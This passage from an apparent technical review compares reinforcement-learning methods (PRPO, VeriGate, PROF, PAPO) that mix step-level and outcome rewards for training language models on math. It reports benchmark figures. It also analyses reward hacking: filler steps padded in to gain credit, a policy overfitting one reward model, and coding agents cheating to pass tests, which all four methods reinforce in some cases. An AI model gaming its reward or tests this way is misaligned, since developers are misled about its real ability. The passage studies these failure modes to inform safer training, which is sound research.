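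The method raised the smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 61.2% to 64.4%. But adding averaged step scores had already reached 64.0%, a difference of only two of the 500 test problems. The method was also sensitive to how the trainer divided solutions and normalised scores. Accuracy was 29.8% when the trainer cut solutions into equal parts and 2.4% when it cut them at random. When the trainer normalised segment scores using their current mean and spread instead of fixed numbers, accuracy rose at first but dropped to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the data. That run had the same outcome term, so shifting the scores does not by itself prevent a collapse.

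*PRPO* addresses poor ways of combining process and outcome rewards, but it relies on the scorer being accurate. A filler segment that scores 0.95 gets an advantage of +2.56 in a correct attempt and +0.56 in an incorrect one, so only the length penalty discourages padding.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, let the answer check decide whenever it can tell attempts apart:

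1. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the trainer uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the step scores.
2. If every answer is right, it makes no update based on rewards.
3. If every answer is wrong, a process reward model scores the steps. Each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the attempt.
4. The trainer normalises these credits across all the steps in the group, and every token receives the advantage of its step.

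Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 45.6% of the MATH training problems, and one pass of ordinary GRPO reduced this only to 39.9%. The next table shows the model's average accuracy on six tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
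| Product of step scores, only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credits on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting step scores to failed groups made the largest difference, especially for the simple product. VeriGate's more detailed credits added about one point. The paper reports that VeriGate improved results by about 20%, but this figure is the average of the relative gains on the six tests. The average score rose by 3.0 points, mostly because of one small test. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points.

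Agrawal and colleagues also checked for overfitting by using a second process reward model that had not been used in training. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the reward model it had trained on and 0.03 from the second. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies answered under 2% of the problems correctly, but the first had learned to get high scores from one particular reward model, and a developer who used only that model would have thought the first policy much better.

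VeriGate limits the damage from a flawed scorer on problems the policy sometimes solves. On problems the policy never solves, the scorer alone determines the training signal, and scorers are also least reliable on these problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched correctness reasonably well on easier problems but poorly on the hardest set.

The way VeriGate adds up credits also allows padding in those groups. Suppose a group has two wrong attempts, one with the three steps from the earlier example and the other with the same three followed by the six filler steps. The first step earns a credit of 2.1 in the short attempt and 7.8 in the padded one, and the average credit over all 12 steps is 3.7. Training therefore discourages every step of the short attempt and encourages the identical steps in the padded one. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling every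 credit in a group by the same amount has no effect, but padding changes only some attempts.

### When the outcome check is wrong

All four methods rely on a correct outcome check. They were developed and trained on mathematics, where a program can compare answers, and none of the papers trains an agent that uses tools. In software engineering, the Qwen Team found that an agent can pass tests by cheating and that faulty tests can reject good work.

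Suppose a process scorer recognises cheating and gives it a very low score (0.1 out of 1 for each step, or 0 from PAPO's judge). The table shows how each method would treat a cheating attempt in two groups of eight attempts. In the first group, two real repairs and two cheats pass the tests. In the second, only one cheat passes. We assume PROF keeps four attempts from each group.

| Method | Two repairs and two cheats pass | Only one cheat passes |
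|---|---|---|
| PROF | Discards the cheats | Encourages the cheat (+1.73) |
| PAPO | Neither encourages nor discourages them (0) | Encourages the cheat (+2.65) |
| *PRPO* | Discourages them (−0.38) | Encourages the cheat (+0.37) |
| VeriGate | Encourages them (+1.00) | Encourages the cheat (+2.65) |

The methods use different scales, so only the signs are comparable. When honest attempts also pass, three of the methods let the scorer reduce or remove the reward for cheating. VeriGate does not, because it ignores the scorer whenever the outcomes differ. When cheating is the only way the policy has found to pass, all four methods reinforce it, even though the scorer has detected it. If the scorer misses the cheating, the methods offer no protection in the first column's case either.

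A check that rejects good work causes different problems. PAPO gives the rejected attempt no credit for its reasoning. PRPO lowers the advantage of every step in the attempt, though the advantage can stay positive for a step with a high enough score. The version of PROF that keeps wrong attempts with low step scores will often discard the attempt, which avoids discouraging good work. If the check rejects every attempt, VeriGate uses the step scores, so the policy can still learn something from a task with a faulty test.

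None of these methods corrects a wrong rule, because they all take the scorer's criteria as given. Potential-based shaping protects against a wrong rule only by ensuring that the best policy under the outcome reward stays the best, whatever function is used as the potential. That policy will still be to cheat if cheating earns the highest outcome reward.
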